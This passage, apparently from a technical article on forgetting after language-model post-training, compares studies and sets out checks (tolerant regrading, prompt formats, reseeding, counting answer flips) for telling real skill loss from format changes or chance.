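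This ranking differs from Tulu 2's at 70B, where DPO harmed multilingual answers more than SFT did. This may be because Thede and colleagues started from models that were already post-trained, so their SFT had existing chat behaviour to overwrite. Their averages also count shorter answers as forgetting, although a user may prefer them. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes are trade-offs. They give no KL values, so the study shows which changes accuracy doesn't capture but not how far the models had moved.

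### Telling the cases apart

Four fairly cheap checks distinguish a lost skill from a change of format or from chance:

| Check | Lost skill | Changed format | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore saved answers with a tolerant grader | Score stays low | Score recovers | Little change |
| Test both models with the old prompt format | Score stays low | Score usually recovers | Little change |
| Repeat with new random seeds | Same questions fail | Same questions fail | Different questions fail |
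| Count right-to-wrong answers | More than between two runs of the old model | More than between two runs | About the same |

Tolerant grading exposed the "1" and "Item 1" problem in Yuan's DPO study. Harmon and colleagues used a second language model to extract the answers, which reduced the apparent losses of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct but did not change the overall trends. However, they also gave the extracting model the correct answer, which may have made the grading lenient.

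Both the base model and the chat model need testing with worked examples and with a chat prompt. A chat model that does badly with worked examples but well with a chat prompt still has the skill, as does a base model that does the reverse. If the chat model fails in every format, it is much more likely to have lost the skill.

Repeated runs show how much of a change is noise. When 150 answers change and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between gains and losses has a standard deviation of √150, or about 12 questions. The one-point fall in the example, which is 10 questions, is therefore well within chance. If 120 of the 150 changes were losses and 30 were gains, the score would fall nine points, which is more than seven standard deviations.

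A single answer per question is still a crude measure, because a model that solves a problem 55% of the time may fail it on any given attempt. Shen and colleagues sample several answers and track each problem's success rate through training. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on code solutions in the order RL had found them, each problem's success rate rose by an average of 41.8 points to its peak, then fell by an average of 12.4. A before-and-after comparison would show only the net gain of 29.4 points. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates as the peak exaggerates both the rise and the fall, so this method needs many samples per problem at every checkpoint.
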